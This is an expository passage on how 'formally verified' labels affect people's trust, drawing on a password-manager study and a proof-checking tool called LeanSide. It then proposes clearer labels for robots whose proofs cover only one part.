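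Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, added a green icon and short explanations to a password manager to mark certain features as formally verified. Ten people used this version, and another five used the ordinary one. When asked which features were verified, six of the ten correctly named the password generator and the storage, but three thought the entire program was verified. One of those three explained that the icon had appeared in several places. The researchers then surveyed 200 people, who were more willing to use a password manager if parts of it were verified.

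The three people's mistake would matter more with a robot. Someone who sees "formally verified" on a delivery robot may assume the label covers the camera and brakes, when it covers only the guard. But the interviews involved very few people, most of whom had never heard of formal verification. The experiments measured what people believed and said they would do, so they don't show whether anyone became careless.

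A "verified" label doesn't always increase confidence. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into a formal language and checks them. When it marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident. One, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was merely surprised. The students' confidence rose substantially once they had compared each translated step with what they meant, which a proof checker can't do for them.

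That is a healthy kind of trust, but pedestrians can't check a robot's model against its brakes the way students can check a proof against their own ideas, so they depend on what the manufacturer tells them. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits, which would also help passengers judge how far to rely on the cars. A label on a formally verified robot could name the part the proof covers and the proof's main conditions. Researchers could compare such a label with one that reads only "formally verified" by measuring how close people let the robot come before they step aside.
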